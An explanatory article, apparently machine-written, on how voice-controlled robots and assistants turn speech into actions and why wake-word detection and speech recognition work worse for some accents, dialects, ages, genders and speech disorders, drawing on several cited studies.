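# How voice-controlled robots and assistants respond to different speakers

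## How a spoken command becomes an action

Voice-controlled machines include smart speakers, the assistants in phones and cars, and a growing number of robots. Speech is attractive because it leaves the rest of the body free. In *Talking with Robots*, Moore (2019) describes the typical setting as "eyes-busy, hands-busy," such as when someone is lifting a load or driving and can't also look for a button.

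People give spoken commands to machines in factories, homes, vehicles and care. *Vocal Communication Between Cobots and Humans to Enhance Productivity and Safety* (Cohen, Faccio and Rozenes, 2025) describes factory workers who tell a cobot, a robot built to share a workspace with people, to fetch a part or move out of the way. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions Amazon's wheeled home robot Astro, which takes orders through the Alexa assistant, and car systems that handle navigation and climate control by voice. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studies a smartwatch assistant that reminds older and chronically ill people to take their medication and can route an emergency call.

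These machines do not work equally well for everyone. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) use "bias" to mean differences in performance between speaker groups, which are sets of people who share an attribute. Relevant attributes include accent, dialect, first language, age and gender. They also include pitch, which is based on the fundamental frequency (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate), and speech disorders such as dysarthria, in which impaired control of the speech muscles makes speech slow, weak or imprecise. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) adds ethnicity, class and education, which shape how people talk but are not directly audible. Everyone belongs to several of these groups, so a bad result for one elderly woman with a strong regional accent does not show which attribute caused it.

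### From the microphone to the motor

Suppose a robot is moving across a room and somebody says "robot, stop". In a conventional system the command passes through five steps.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Sound in the room | A digital signal |
| Wake-word detector | The digital signal, continuously | A yes or no: did someone say "robot"? |
| Automatic speech recognition (ASR) | The signal that belongs to the command | The text "stop" |
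| Interpretation | The text | A structured command, such as *action: stop; object: robot* |
| Action | The structured command | A halted motor |

The microphone picks up the machine's own noise along with the speaker's voice. Li and colleagues give the example of NAO, a small humanoid robot whose microphones are close to its cooling fans. A soft voice is therefore at a disadvantage even before any software processes the sound.

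The wake-word detector is a small program that waits for one fixed phrase. The test set-up in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows the usual procedure. The software scores how closely a 1.5-second window of sound resembles the phrase, compares the score with a threshold, then shifts the window by a tenth of a second and repeats. Nothing else happens until a score reaches the threshold. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant for personal computers, discards all speech before the wake phrase so that chatter in the room cannot set off an action. But if the detector doesn't recognize a speaker's "robot", the system won't act on the "stop" that follows, however clearly it is spoken.

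Some devices can recognize certain commands without sending them to a server. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a wake-word model of less than 2 megabytes for an Amazon Echo speaker. The model also detects the word "Stop", which the device uses to interrupt a request in progress. For ordinary requests, the device sends audio to a server, but only after it detects the wake word. Many robots also run the wake-word detector on board and the speech recognizer in the cloud, so their response to a command depends on the network as well as on the speaker's voice.

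Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the recorded speech into text. In the common design, described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the software first records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band, producing one vector of numbers every 10 milliseconds. A neural network converts the sequence of vectors into an internal representation, and a second network produces the text from it piece by piece, taking into account the text it has already produced. This context helps the system recognize a blurred word in a long sentence, but there is almost no context to help with a one-word command such as "stop".

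The software also has to decide when the speaker has finished. The operating-room assistant in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) records until it detects four seconds of silence. That delay may be acceptable for calling up a scan, but a moving robot could not wait that long. A much shorter limit, however, risks cutting off people who pause between words.

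Interpretation converts text into something a machine can execute. "Stop" needs very little interpretation, but "Turn the left box clockwise 270 degrees", one of the factory commands in Cohen and colleagues, has to yield an object, its location, a direction and an extent, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. At this stage, the recognizer's errors look like ordinary words. Schneider and colleagues cite a German transcript with *Tasten* (buttons) where the user had said *Tassen* (cups). In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a request to turn down the heat became an instruction to deactivate the "feet". Many systems attach a confidence value to their interpretation and, if it is too low, ask the user to rephrase instead of acting.

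Finally, the structured command goes to the software that controls the device. *Adaptive Edge-Cloud Inference for Speech-to-Action Systems Using ASR and Large Language Models* (2025) calls this software the execution layer, which identifies the target device and sends it the matching control signal.

### Models that take in the voice itself

A newer design skips the transcript and uses an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound as input, so its answer can depend on the voice as well as the words. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) uses such a model to let a humanoid robot hold conversations, both to avoid the accumulated delays of separate stages and to keep intonation, which a transcript loses.

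A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Most VLAs expect the instruction as text, so a speech recognition system must first transcribe a spoken command. *Audio-Language-Action Models with Direct Speech Conditioning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) instead describes a model that takes encoded speech directly and produces the movements.

The older chain is still the mainstream design in real applications, according to *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026). It also makes failures easier to investigate, because each step leaves an output that a person can inspect. A direct model turns the spoken "stop" into a movement, and there may be no intermediate text to check. Even so, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some speech models behave much like a recognizer followed by a language model, including in the errors they make.

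### What the measures count

Word error rate (WER) belongs to the ASR step. It compares the software's text with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words (*S*), the deleted words (*D*) and the inserted words (*I*), using the alignment that needs the fewest corrections. It then divides by the number of words the person actually spoke (*N*):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If a person says "robot stop the left arm" and the software returns "a robot shop the arm", it has inserted "a", substituted "shop" for "stop" and deleted "left". Three errors in five spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 60%. Because insertions count as errors, the WER can exceed 100%. If the software transcribes the single word "stop" as "it's the top", one substitution and two insertions give a WER of 300%.

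Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. This is a serious limitation for commands. If "please stop" is transcribed as "police stop" or "please top", the WER is 50% in both cases. A simple interpreter could still halt the robot from the first transcript, but not from the second, because the word "stop" is missing.

A false rejection is a command that someone spoke but the system did not detect or did not accept. A false acceptance is a command that the system registers although nobody gave it. Both terms are used mainly for wake-word detection, where *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021) describes a false rejection as the device ignoring the user and a false acceptance as the device waking up when it shouldn't. They also apply to interpretation, where low confidence can lead the system to refuse a valid command, so a published rate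 means little without the name of the step it describes.

The false rejection rate is the fraction of spoken commands that the system wrongly rejects. False acceptances are harder to express as a fraction, because the sound from an evening of television does not divide into a clear number of "non-commands". Kim and colleagues therefore report false alarms per hour when they test on continuous sound.

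Command success rate is the share of spoken commands after which the machine does what the speaker asked, so it covers the whole chain. It also captures a failure that the other measures can miss, in which the system accepts a real command but carries out the wrong one. Park and colleagues define success in three ways, which can give one system quite different rates on the same recordings. Their "strict" rate counts only commands that every stage handles correctly. Their "single-pass" rate also counts commands where a later stage repairs an earlier error, as when their language model changes a transcribed "city" back to "CT". Their "multi-pass" rate allows up to three failed rounds before the right result.

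To compare speaker groups, researchers either subtract one group's rate from another's or express the gap as a proportion. Error rates of 5% and 10% differ by five points, as do 40% and 45%, but the higher rate is double the lower in the first pair and only an eighth higher in the second. Patel and colleagues also distinguish between comparing groups with the best-served group and comparing them with a "norm" group, such as adult native speakers, which can give different results for the same system.

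### How small losses add up

Leave the microphone aside and four steps remain at which software or machinery can lose the command. If $p_k$ is the share of commands reaching step *k* that come out of it correctly, and no later step repairs an error, then

$$\text{command success rate} = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

If each of the four steps succeeds 99% of the time, about 96% of commands succeed. At 90% per step, only about 66% do. Gaps between groups of speakers also grow with each step. If the success rate per step is 99% for one group and 95% for another, about 96% of the first group's commands succeed, compared with 81% of the second's, so a gap of four points per step becomes a gap of about 15 points at the end.

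The formula uses each step's success rate on the commands that *reached* it. Developers usually test each component separately, on all commands or on a different set of recordings, so their published figures rarely fit the formula. The same utterances tend to cause difficulty at several steps. A voice that the detector barely registers is likely to be hard for the recognizer too, but the recognizer never processes the commands that the detector rejects. Suppose four components each handle 90% of the same set of commands. If all four fail on the same tenth, 90% of the commands still succeed. If their failures never overlap, 60% succeed. The 66% figure assumes that the failures are unrelated.

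When failures overlap, the average success rate is higher, but the same speakers may be failing repeatedly. Repeating a command also helps less than one might hope, because the speaker uses the same voice each time. A second attempt would raise the success rate from 66% to about 88% if the two attempts were independent.

### Why two speakers get different results

One cause is the sound of the voice. According to Patel and colleagues, children's voices are higher than adults', and women generally have a higher fundamental frequency than men because their vocal tracts are shorter and their vocal folds lighter. They also note that in old age, reduced control of the vocal organs brings pauses and a slower rate. Accent also affects how speech sounds. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) ties it to how a person produces sounds, above all to phonology (the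 system of speech sounds) and prosody (rhythm and melody). Someone who says "tes'" for "test" is using the same word with a different pronunciation, but software trained mostly on other pronunciations may miss it, either when detecting the wake word or when transcribing the command.

Word choice and grammar are a separate cause of errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) distinguishes them from pronunciation. Its example of a grammatical feature is the null copula, the regular omission of "is" or "are", as in "She happy". A recognizer built around the standard form may add a word that nobody said or get a neighboring one wrong. Vocabulary can also cause a failure when the transcript is correct. If a person shouts "robot, hold up" but the developers listed only "stop" and "halt", the interpretation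 step can't match the order to a command.

The remaining cause is how a system treats a speaker it perceives as belonging to a group, even if it recognizes the words perfectly. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) notes that traits such as age and accent can change the right response to an identical transcript. For example, a household robot might reasonably fetch a kitchen knife for an adult but refuse a child. But a system that responds to these traits could also give someone a worse answer because of their accent. In a conventional chain, the interpretation step receives only text, so the sound of the voice cannot influence it in this way, though dialect grammar remains in the transcript and can suggest who is speaking.

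These causes mix in natural speech, so telling them apart takes planning. If everyone reads the same sentence in the same room and the transcripts differ in accuracy, the sound of the voice is probably the cause. If the transcript is right but no command comes out, the wording is worth checking. A test for unequal treatment should keep the words fixed and change only the voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) recommends this kind of data for speech models. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) recommends first checking how accurately each model transcribes each accent, so that a recognition error is not mistaken for a prejudiced answer.

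## Detecting the wake word

*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a wake-word detector that researchers at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica built for the phrase "OK Aura". The software cuts each 1.5-second window of sound into 29 overlapping tenth-of-a-second slices and reduces each slice to 13 numbers that describe its loudness and how its energy is spread across frequencies. A neural network with about 146,000 adjustable values processes the slices in order and produces a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for detection. A Pixel XL phone takes about 25 milliseconds to score one window.

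Some products check for the wake word twice. *Improving Voice Trigger Detection with Metric Learning* (Nayak, Higuchi and colleagues, 2022) describes an Apple system in which a very small network picks out candidate stretches of sound and a larger model scores them again. The larger model can reject a false candidate, but it can't recover a phrase that the small network didn't pass on.

### One threshold for every voice

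Suppose ten people from each of two groups say the wake word once. Group A's scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.58. Group B's voices are less like the ones in the training data, and each of its scores is 0.15 lower than the corresponding score in Group A, from 0.80 down to 0.43. That evening, nine snippets of television dialogue sound enough like the wake word to score 0.62, 0.57, 0.54, 0.52, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44, 0.43 and 0.41.

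| Threshold | False rejections, group A | False rejections, group B | False acceptances from the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 |

A developer who will tolerate one false acceptance per evening sets the threshold at 0.6, and people in group B then have to repeat themselves three times as often as people in group A. The detector applies the same threshold to everyone, and the harm comes from where that threshold falls within each group's scores. The gap in detection rates is 40 points at a threshold of 0.7, 20 points at 0.6, and 10 points at 0.5. A developer who tests only on group A would never notice the gap, and would see little reason to lower the threshold and accept three more false acceptances for one more detection in ten.

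Giving group B its own threshold of 0.45 would cut its false rejections to one in ten, the same as group A's at 0.6. But six of the television clips would then wake the device, and the device would have to identify the speaker's group before it had recognized a word.

The best evidence on separate thresholds comes from a related task, speaker verification, in which software scores how closely a voice matches a known person's. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes work by Jain and Wang, who chose separate thresholds for each gender and for children of different ages. At the same false acceptance rate, this reduced false rejections for the groups that a shared threshold had disadvantaged. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) compares each group's error at the shared threshold with the lowest error it could have had at its own threshold. The ratio averaged 1.37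 for women and 1.09 for men, so women could benefit more from separate thresholds.

A shared threshold can also cause more false alarms for some speakers. In *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022), the false alarm rate rose sharply for speakers with accents that were rare in the training data. Their scores were too high for the threshold, so lowering it would have caused even more false alarms. It is less clear whether wake-word detectors have the same problem. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* found no noteworthy difference between female and male speakers in accidental triggers of smart speakers.

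Companies can't count false rejections from their own records because no audio reaches the server until something triggers the device, as *Multi-task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection* (2020), also from Apple, points out. For one of its test sets, the Apple team therefore put devices with extra logging into homes and ran a first detector with a very low threshold, which saved anything that vaguely resembled the phrase. Users reviewed the recordings themselves. This gives a nearly unbiased false rejection rate, though it still misses any voice that scores below the low threshold.

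### The OK Aura study

López and colleagues used a corpus of about 5,800 Spanish recordings from 546 speakers, mostly for training and validation. The test set has 575 recordings from 47 people, 20 women and 27 men. Nobody in it is under 21. Only one person is over 50, and the researchers left that person's seven recordings out of the comparison. Twenty-six speakers have accents from central southern Spain, seven from the north and seven from the south, and four are non-native speakers.

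Their measure is the F1 score, which combines false rejections (*FR*) and false acceptances (*FA*) with the number of wake words correctly detected (*TP*):

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FA + FR}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The middle column below shows the results for the ordinary detector, and the right-hand column shows the results for one the researchers trained with frequency masking.

| Speaker group | Baseline F1 | F1 with frequency masking |
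|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9863 | 0.9828 |
| Women | 0.9825 | 0.9851 |
| Age 21–30 | 0.9956 | 0.9880 |
| Age 31–40 | 0.9828 | 0.9828 |
| Age 41–50 | 0.9827 | 0.9847 |
| Central southern Spain | 0.9873 | 0.9835 |
| Southern Spain | 0.9818 | 0.9818 |
| Northern Spain | 0.9781 | 0.9781 |
| Non-native | 0.9870 | 0.9870 |

The baseline gaps between the best and worst groups are small, at 0.0038 for sex, 0.0129 for age and 0.0092 for accent. López and colleagues link them to imbalances in the training data. That fits the accent results, since speakers from central southern Spain dominate the data and score well, while those from the north have few recordings and score worst. But speakers aged 41 to 50 supplied the most data and still have the lowest score of the three age groups, so the explanation doesn't fit the age results.

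Very few errors lie behind these decimals. If the 70 northern recordings that the results table counts all contain the wake word, three false rejections and no false acceptances produce exactly 0.9781. A fourth rejection would lower the score to 0.9706 and nearly double the accent gap. One person with a cold could do that. (How many speakers a test needs is a matter for the section on choosing speakers.)

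Frequency masking blanks out a randomly placed band of frequencies in a fifth of the training recordings. This is meant to keep the network from relying on one region of the spectrum, such as the region that carries a speaker's pitch, and make it use a wider range of frequencies. The method has the advantage of needing no labels for sex, age or accent, which companies often lack or have privacy reasons not to collect.

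The paper reports that masking reduced the gap by 39.94% for sex, 83.65% for age and 40.48% for accent. Its table of scores supports only the figure for sex, where the gap shrinks from 0.0038 to 0.0023 but changes direction, with women now ahead of men. For age, the gap falls from 0.0129 to 0.0052, or about 60%. For accent, it falls from 0.0092 to 0.0089, or about 3%. The accent reduction is close to the reported 40% only if non-native speakers are left out, which puts the gap after masking at 0.0054.

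The score for northern speakers, whom the baseline served worst, is 0.9781 both before and after masking. The gap narrows because the central southern score falls from 0.9873 to 0.9835, or about two more errors in 278 recordings. Philosophers call it leveling down when a gap shrinks only because the better-off lose. The results by age are similar, with the top score dropping by 0.0076 and the lowest score in the table rising by 0.0001. Masking does help speakers aged 41 to 50 and women a little. But a percentage reduction in a gap doesn't show whether the detector got better for the worst-served group or worse for everyone else, so papers need to publish the scores alongside it.

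The other techniques in the study gave mixed results. Randomly boosting and cutting parts of the spectrum reduced the sex gap by 88% but widened the accent gap by 40%. Training the small detector to imitate a much larger speech model reduced the sex gap by 67% but widened the accent gap by 20%. Each score reflects only a handful of errors, so these changes are hard to tell from chance. López and colleagues advise caution about groups with few speakers. They also note that F1 doesn't show whether a group suffers false rejections or false acceptances, and that a threshold other than 0.5 might change the results.

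### Design choices and the gap between men and women

An engineer can also change the gap between speakers without changing the recordings. In *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained 17,280 small networks on five datasets of spoken keywords in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, varying the settings that engineers routinely choose. Telling a few dozen keywords apart is slightly different from detecting one wake phrase, but both tasks use the same kind of network.

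They scored each network with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. They then compared each group's score with the overall score:

$$\text{reliability bias} = \sum_i \left| \ln\left(\frac{\text{score}_i}{\text{score}_{\text{overall}}}\right) \right|$$

For two groups, one scoring above the overall score and one below, this measure is the logarithm of the ratio between their scores. A value of 0.01 means one group's score is about 1% higher than the other's.

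The sampling rate is how many times per second the device measures the sound. Cheap hardware often takes 8,000 measurements per second, while better hardware takes 16,000, and the lower rate loses all sound above 4,000 hertz. The lower rate reduced accuracy in all five datasets and increased the typical bias in all but the Kinyarwanda one. A lighter network, designed to respond faster, also reduced accuracy and tended to increase bias, though less markedly.

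Whether the networks worked better for men or for women depended mostly on the dataset. Those trained on the German and French data and on one of the two English datasets worked better for men, while those trained on the Kinyarwanda data worked better for women. On the other English dataset, Google Speech Commands, the result for the lighter network at the lower sampling rate depended on its input. It worked better for women when the input was the energy in each frequency band, and better for men when the input was a compressed summary of those energies, which is the kind of input the OK Aura detector uses. Hutiri and colleagues had balanced men and women in every training batch, so a shortage of women's recordings doesn't explain the bias.

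Pruning compresses a network by setting many of its connections to zero and retraining the rest. In 12,168 pruning runs, removing 20% or 50% of the connections typically changed very little. The effect of removing 90% depended on how large the corrections were during retraining. With the smallest corrections, the median score fell by more than 0.5 and the median bias rose by 0.18. In a previously unbiased network, that increase would put one group's score about 20% above the other's. Larger corrections avoided most of the damage.

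Because ordinary settings affect the bias so much, an engineer can reduce it by training many candidate models, keeping those within 1.5% of the best accuracy and picking the least biased. For the lighter network at the lower sampling rate on Google Speech Commands, this reduced the bias from 0.041 to 0.0018, while the accuracy score fell only from 0.778 to 0.775.

That result may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose among 864 candidates for each combination of network and sampling rate, apparently using the same test recordings that supplied the final scores, so part of the winner's evenness is probably luck. In four of the datasets, they also split the recordings by speaker-keyword pair, so the same person could say one word in the training data and another in the test data. This is an easier test than one on speakers whose voices were not used in training. The score also gives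 missed words and false activations equal weight, although, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, an emergency device that misses "help" does more harm than a lamp that comes on by mistake.

### Enrolling the user's own voice

Many devices prompt a new owner to record a few phrases. Developers can use these enrollment recordings to adapt the detector to a voice it would otherwise miss, or to make it respond only to the owner.

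Adaptation seems to matter most for the people the standard detector works least well for. In *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded people with and without dysarthria saying ten Mandarin wake words and trained a detector in three stages.

| Training | Test speakers | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech without dysarthria | 2 without dysarthria | 0% | 1.5% |
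| Speech without dysarthria | 6 with dysarthria | 37.1% | 16.3% |
| Plus 13 other people with dysarthria | 6 with dysarthria | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Plus 3 minutes of the user's own speech | 6 with dysarthria | 8.3% | 5.6% |

Both kinds of error are far higher in the second row than in the first. Changing the threshold would only reduce one kind by increasing the other, so the detector needs to be trained on these voices. Training on other people with dysarthria halved the false rejections but did little to reduce the false acceptances. It also made the results worse for the participant whose speech was clearest, presumably because that person sounded unlike the rest. Training on three minutes of the user's own speech helped much more, though results were still relatively poor for the participant who was hardest to understand. Three minutes of recording is also a lot to ask of someone who finds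 speaking an effort. With only eight test speakers, the percentages are rough, but a difference between 0% and 37% is unlikely to come from the choice of speakers alone.

The gains are smaller in a broader population. In Apple's test with 72 speakers, Nayak and colleagues used five recordings from each person and reduced false rejections from 3.8% to 2.4%, at a threshold that allowed one false acceptance per 100 hours. They say they did the work partly because accented speakers are poorly served, but they report only an average.

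*Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information* (Labrador, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports results by group for the wake phrases "Okay Google" and "Hey Google". The detector receives a numerical profile of the user's voice, computed from an earlier recording of the wake phrase. The table shows the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common.

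| English accent | All ages, standard | All ages, enrolled | Under 12, standard | Under 12, enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.31% | 3.26% | 3.70% | 2.79% |
| United States | 3.74% | 3.75% | 4.98% | 4.43% |
| Great Britain | 0.60% | 0.63% | 1.85% | 1.59% |
| Australia | 0.78% | 0.67% | 1.07% | 0.84% |

Enrollment helped children in all four countries, most of all in India. Across all ages, it made almost no difference except in Australia, and British speakers did very slightly worse with it. When the researchers computed a user's profile from any recording of that user instead of from the wake phrase, the error rate for Indian speakers rose to 3.81%, higher than with no enrollment.

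However, calculating the equal error rate separately for each group in effect gives each group its own threshold. A real device has one threshold for everybody, so these figures leave out the harm that the worked example illustrates.

The adapted detector was useless for people who skipped enrollment, because its error rate rose from 1.88% to 39.54% without a voice profile. Labrador and colleagues fixed this by withholding the profile at random during training. This lowered the error rate without enrollment to 2.03%, slightly above the standard detector's 1.93%.

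Other developers let the device keep learning after setup. *Self-Learning for Personalized Keyword Spotting on Ultra-Low-Power Audio Sensors* (Rusci, Paci and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few recordings of the user. The device compares new sounds with them, labels close matches as the keyword and distant ones as something else, and retrains itself on these labels. Accuracy rose by up to 19.2% on one dataset and 16.0% on another. *OnDA* (Risso, Burrello and Jahier Pagliari, 2026) adds pruning to this scheme, using the owner's speech to decide which parts of the network to remove. The resulting model matched the accuracy of one standard network and was almost ten times smaller. Risso and colleagues report averages across users, so it is unclear whether this method avoids the bias that Hutiri and colleagues found after heavy pruning. Another concern is that a person whose speech varies a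 lot from day to day will produce fewer close matches, and the device may learn from its own labeling mistakes.

Using enrollment to shut other people out makes the detector miss more genuine wake words. In *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) multiply a score for the phrase by a score for the match with the enrolled voice. A phrase score of 0.8 and a voice score of 0.6 give 0.48, which fails a threshold of 0.5 even though each score alone would pass. On the easier of their two main tests, with false acceptances held at 1%, the detector rejected 6.7% of genuine wake words when anyone could wake the device and 29.5% when only the enrolled person could. The second task is harder because accepting a stranger who says the right phrase now counts as an error. The detector is also designed to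 reject a bystander's "robot, stop". Hu and colleagues give no results by speaker group, so their tests don't show whose wake words make up the 29.5%.

A wake word is too short to identify a voice well. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) examines systems that skip enrollment and use the wake word as the sample of the user's voice, to ignore other people during the command that follows. In noise, one such system wrongly rejected a substantial fraction of genuine users. Another, which labels who is speaking when, attributed the wake word and the command to different people in 330 (24.2%) of the recordings in which the same person said both.

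## Transcribing accents and dialects

A speech recognizer learns from recordings with matching transcripts. Training repeatedly adjusts the recognizer's network to give the words in the transcripts a higher probability. After thousands of recordings of "next", the network links the word to a range of sounds. If nearly all the speakers pronounced the final "t", "nex'" falls near the edge of that range, and the network may transcribe it as "neck".

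A speech recognition network learns which words usually occur together, so it can recognize "nex'" as "next" more easily in "play the nex' song" than on its own.

When a speaker has an accent, a speech recognizer's typical error is to replace the right word with a similar-sounding one. With a dialect, it may also add a word that nobody said or replace a local word with a more common one.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists transcription errors that occurred with particular pronunciations. The right-hand column below adds common commands that contain the same sounds.

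| Pronunciation | Transcription error | Commands at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the last consonant of a cluster | "next" became "neck" | "next", "left", "hold" |
| Uses the same vowel in "pin" and "pen" | "pin" became "pen" | "ten", "send", "end" |
| Uses different vowels in "cot" and "caught" | "caught" became "cot" | "off", "pause", "call" |

Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, so a recognizer trained mostly on their speech has few examples from which to learn the difference between the vowels. This could explain the result in the last row, even though those speakers make the clearer distinction.

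### The 2020 study of five commercial systems

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference on this subject, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The test used 2,141 snippets from each group, matched on length and on the speaker's age and gender, for a total of 19.8 hours.

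The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors (27% against 15%) and Apple's the most (45% against 23%), but the relative gap was similar in both. Black men had the highest average WER, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The racial gap was even larger among the worst transcripts, with a WER above 50% for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

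Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Recognizers of that period generally had an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, and a language model, which predicts the next word from the previous ones. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because 98% to 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output. The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers tried three public ones, including GPT-2. On average, the Black speakers' wording was easier for all three to predict, perhaps because it contained fewer different words. But "he a pastor" was much less predictable for GPT-2 than "he's a pastor".

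To test pronunciation more directly, they found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that both Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had said.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

That averages about 19% against 10% across the five systems. The ratio is still roughly two to one, although the gap has fallen from 16 points to 10. Pronunciation and rhythm are therefore enough to cause a large disparity. The test can't rule out that grammar also contributes, because phrases that both groups say in identical words rarely contain grammar that only one group uses.

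Error rates also varied by place. A linguist counted the features of African American English in a sample of 150 snippets and divided by the number of words. This "dialect density" was highest in Princeville, North Carolina (0.19), lower in Washington, DC (0.088) and lowest in Rochester, New York (0.047). The median WERs were 38%, 31% and 20%, respectively. The systems transcribed Rochester's Black speakers about as accurately as the white speakers in Sacramento, whose median was 18%, which suggests that the errors depended more on dialect than on anything else the Black speakers had in common.

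The study's main weakness is that all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so part of the gap may be regional. Koenecke and colleagues reply that their two Californian sites had similar error rates despite being very different, and that errors rose with dialect density. But the Princeville interviews, which had the highest dialect density, were also the only ones recorded on cassette tape, so the comparison between sites can't fully separate the effects of dialect and sound quality. Scott and colleagues cite later work by Changye Li, Trevor Cohen and Serguei Pakhomov (2024) that treats audio quality as a confounding factor. The snippets also averaged 17 seconds of conversation, much longer than most commands, and companies have kept updating their systems since the study.

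### Which features of speech cause the errors

Scott and colleagues avoided the regional problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Their 16 speakers were two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people. Each person read single words in the phrase "write ___ today", which is closer to a command than interview speech is. The paper came out in October 2025, but the tests date from 2022.

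| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

A gap remains among speakers from the same region, though for African American speakers it is smaller than in 2020, at an average of 20% against 15%. Because each group has only four people, one unusual speaker could account for a figure such as IBM's 35%.

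The paper attributes the disparities mainly to vowels, in particular those in "caught" and "pen", but its own counts give this little support. In Apple's transcripts, 13 of 1,854 errors for African American speakers and 10 of 1,218 for white speakers coincided with one of the three pronunciations in the first table above. Those pronunciations can produce errors, but they explain almost none of the difference between the groups.

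Mojarad and Tang tested five openly available recognizers on a much larger dataset of 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They compared utterances that contained a dialect feature with similar ones without it. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the word error rate (WER) by 10 to 14 points in every system, or by 3 to 9 points in a second set of utterances that also contained consonant clusters. Dropping the end of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", raised the WER of the whole utterance by about three points at most.

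For commands, the effect on the individual word matters more. The odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. If a system transcribes the full pronunciation correctly 80% of the time, halving the odds gives 67% for the reduced pronunciation. One such error hardly changes the WER of a long sentence, but it makes the transcription of a one-word command entirely wrong. Grammar matters less for commands such as "hold" or "turn left", which have no "is" to omit, but it could still affect spoken questions.

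This also helps reconcile the two studies. The snippets that Koenecke and colleagues coded averaged 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical features. Pronunciation could therefore account for most of the overall gap, even though a single missing "is" causes more errors where it occurs.

The estimate for consonant clusters is probably too low. Software labeled whether each speaker had dropped the consonant, and it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%. The annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Random labeling errors tend to make a real effect look smaller. Some of the recorded errors may be faithful transcriptions, though, since one model often seemed to write "tes" when the speaker said "tes". A device that only accepts "test" would still reject the word.

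All five recognizers are old or small by current standards. In the two families that Mojarad and Tang could compare, the larger or better-trained version made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to these two features did not consistently decrease. Other research they reviewed suggests that the causes vary by language and dialect. For Newcastle English, pronunciation caused most of the errors, and local words and grammar also contributed. For Dutch and Mandarin, differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the bias.

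### How recent systems perform

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, looked at whether accent gaps have closed over time. They tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English.

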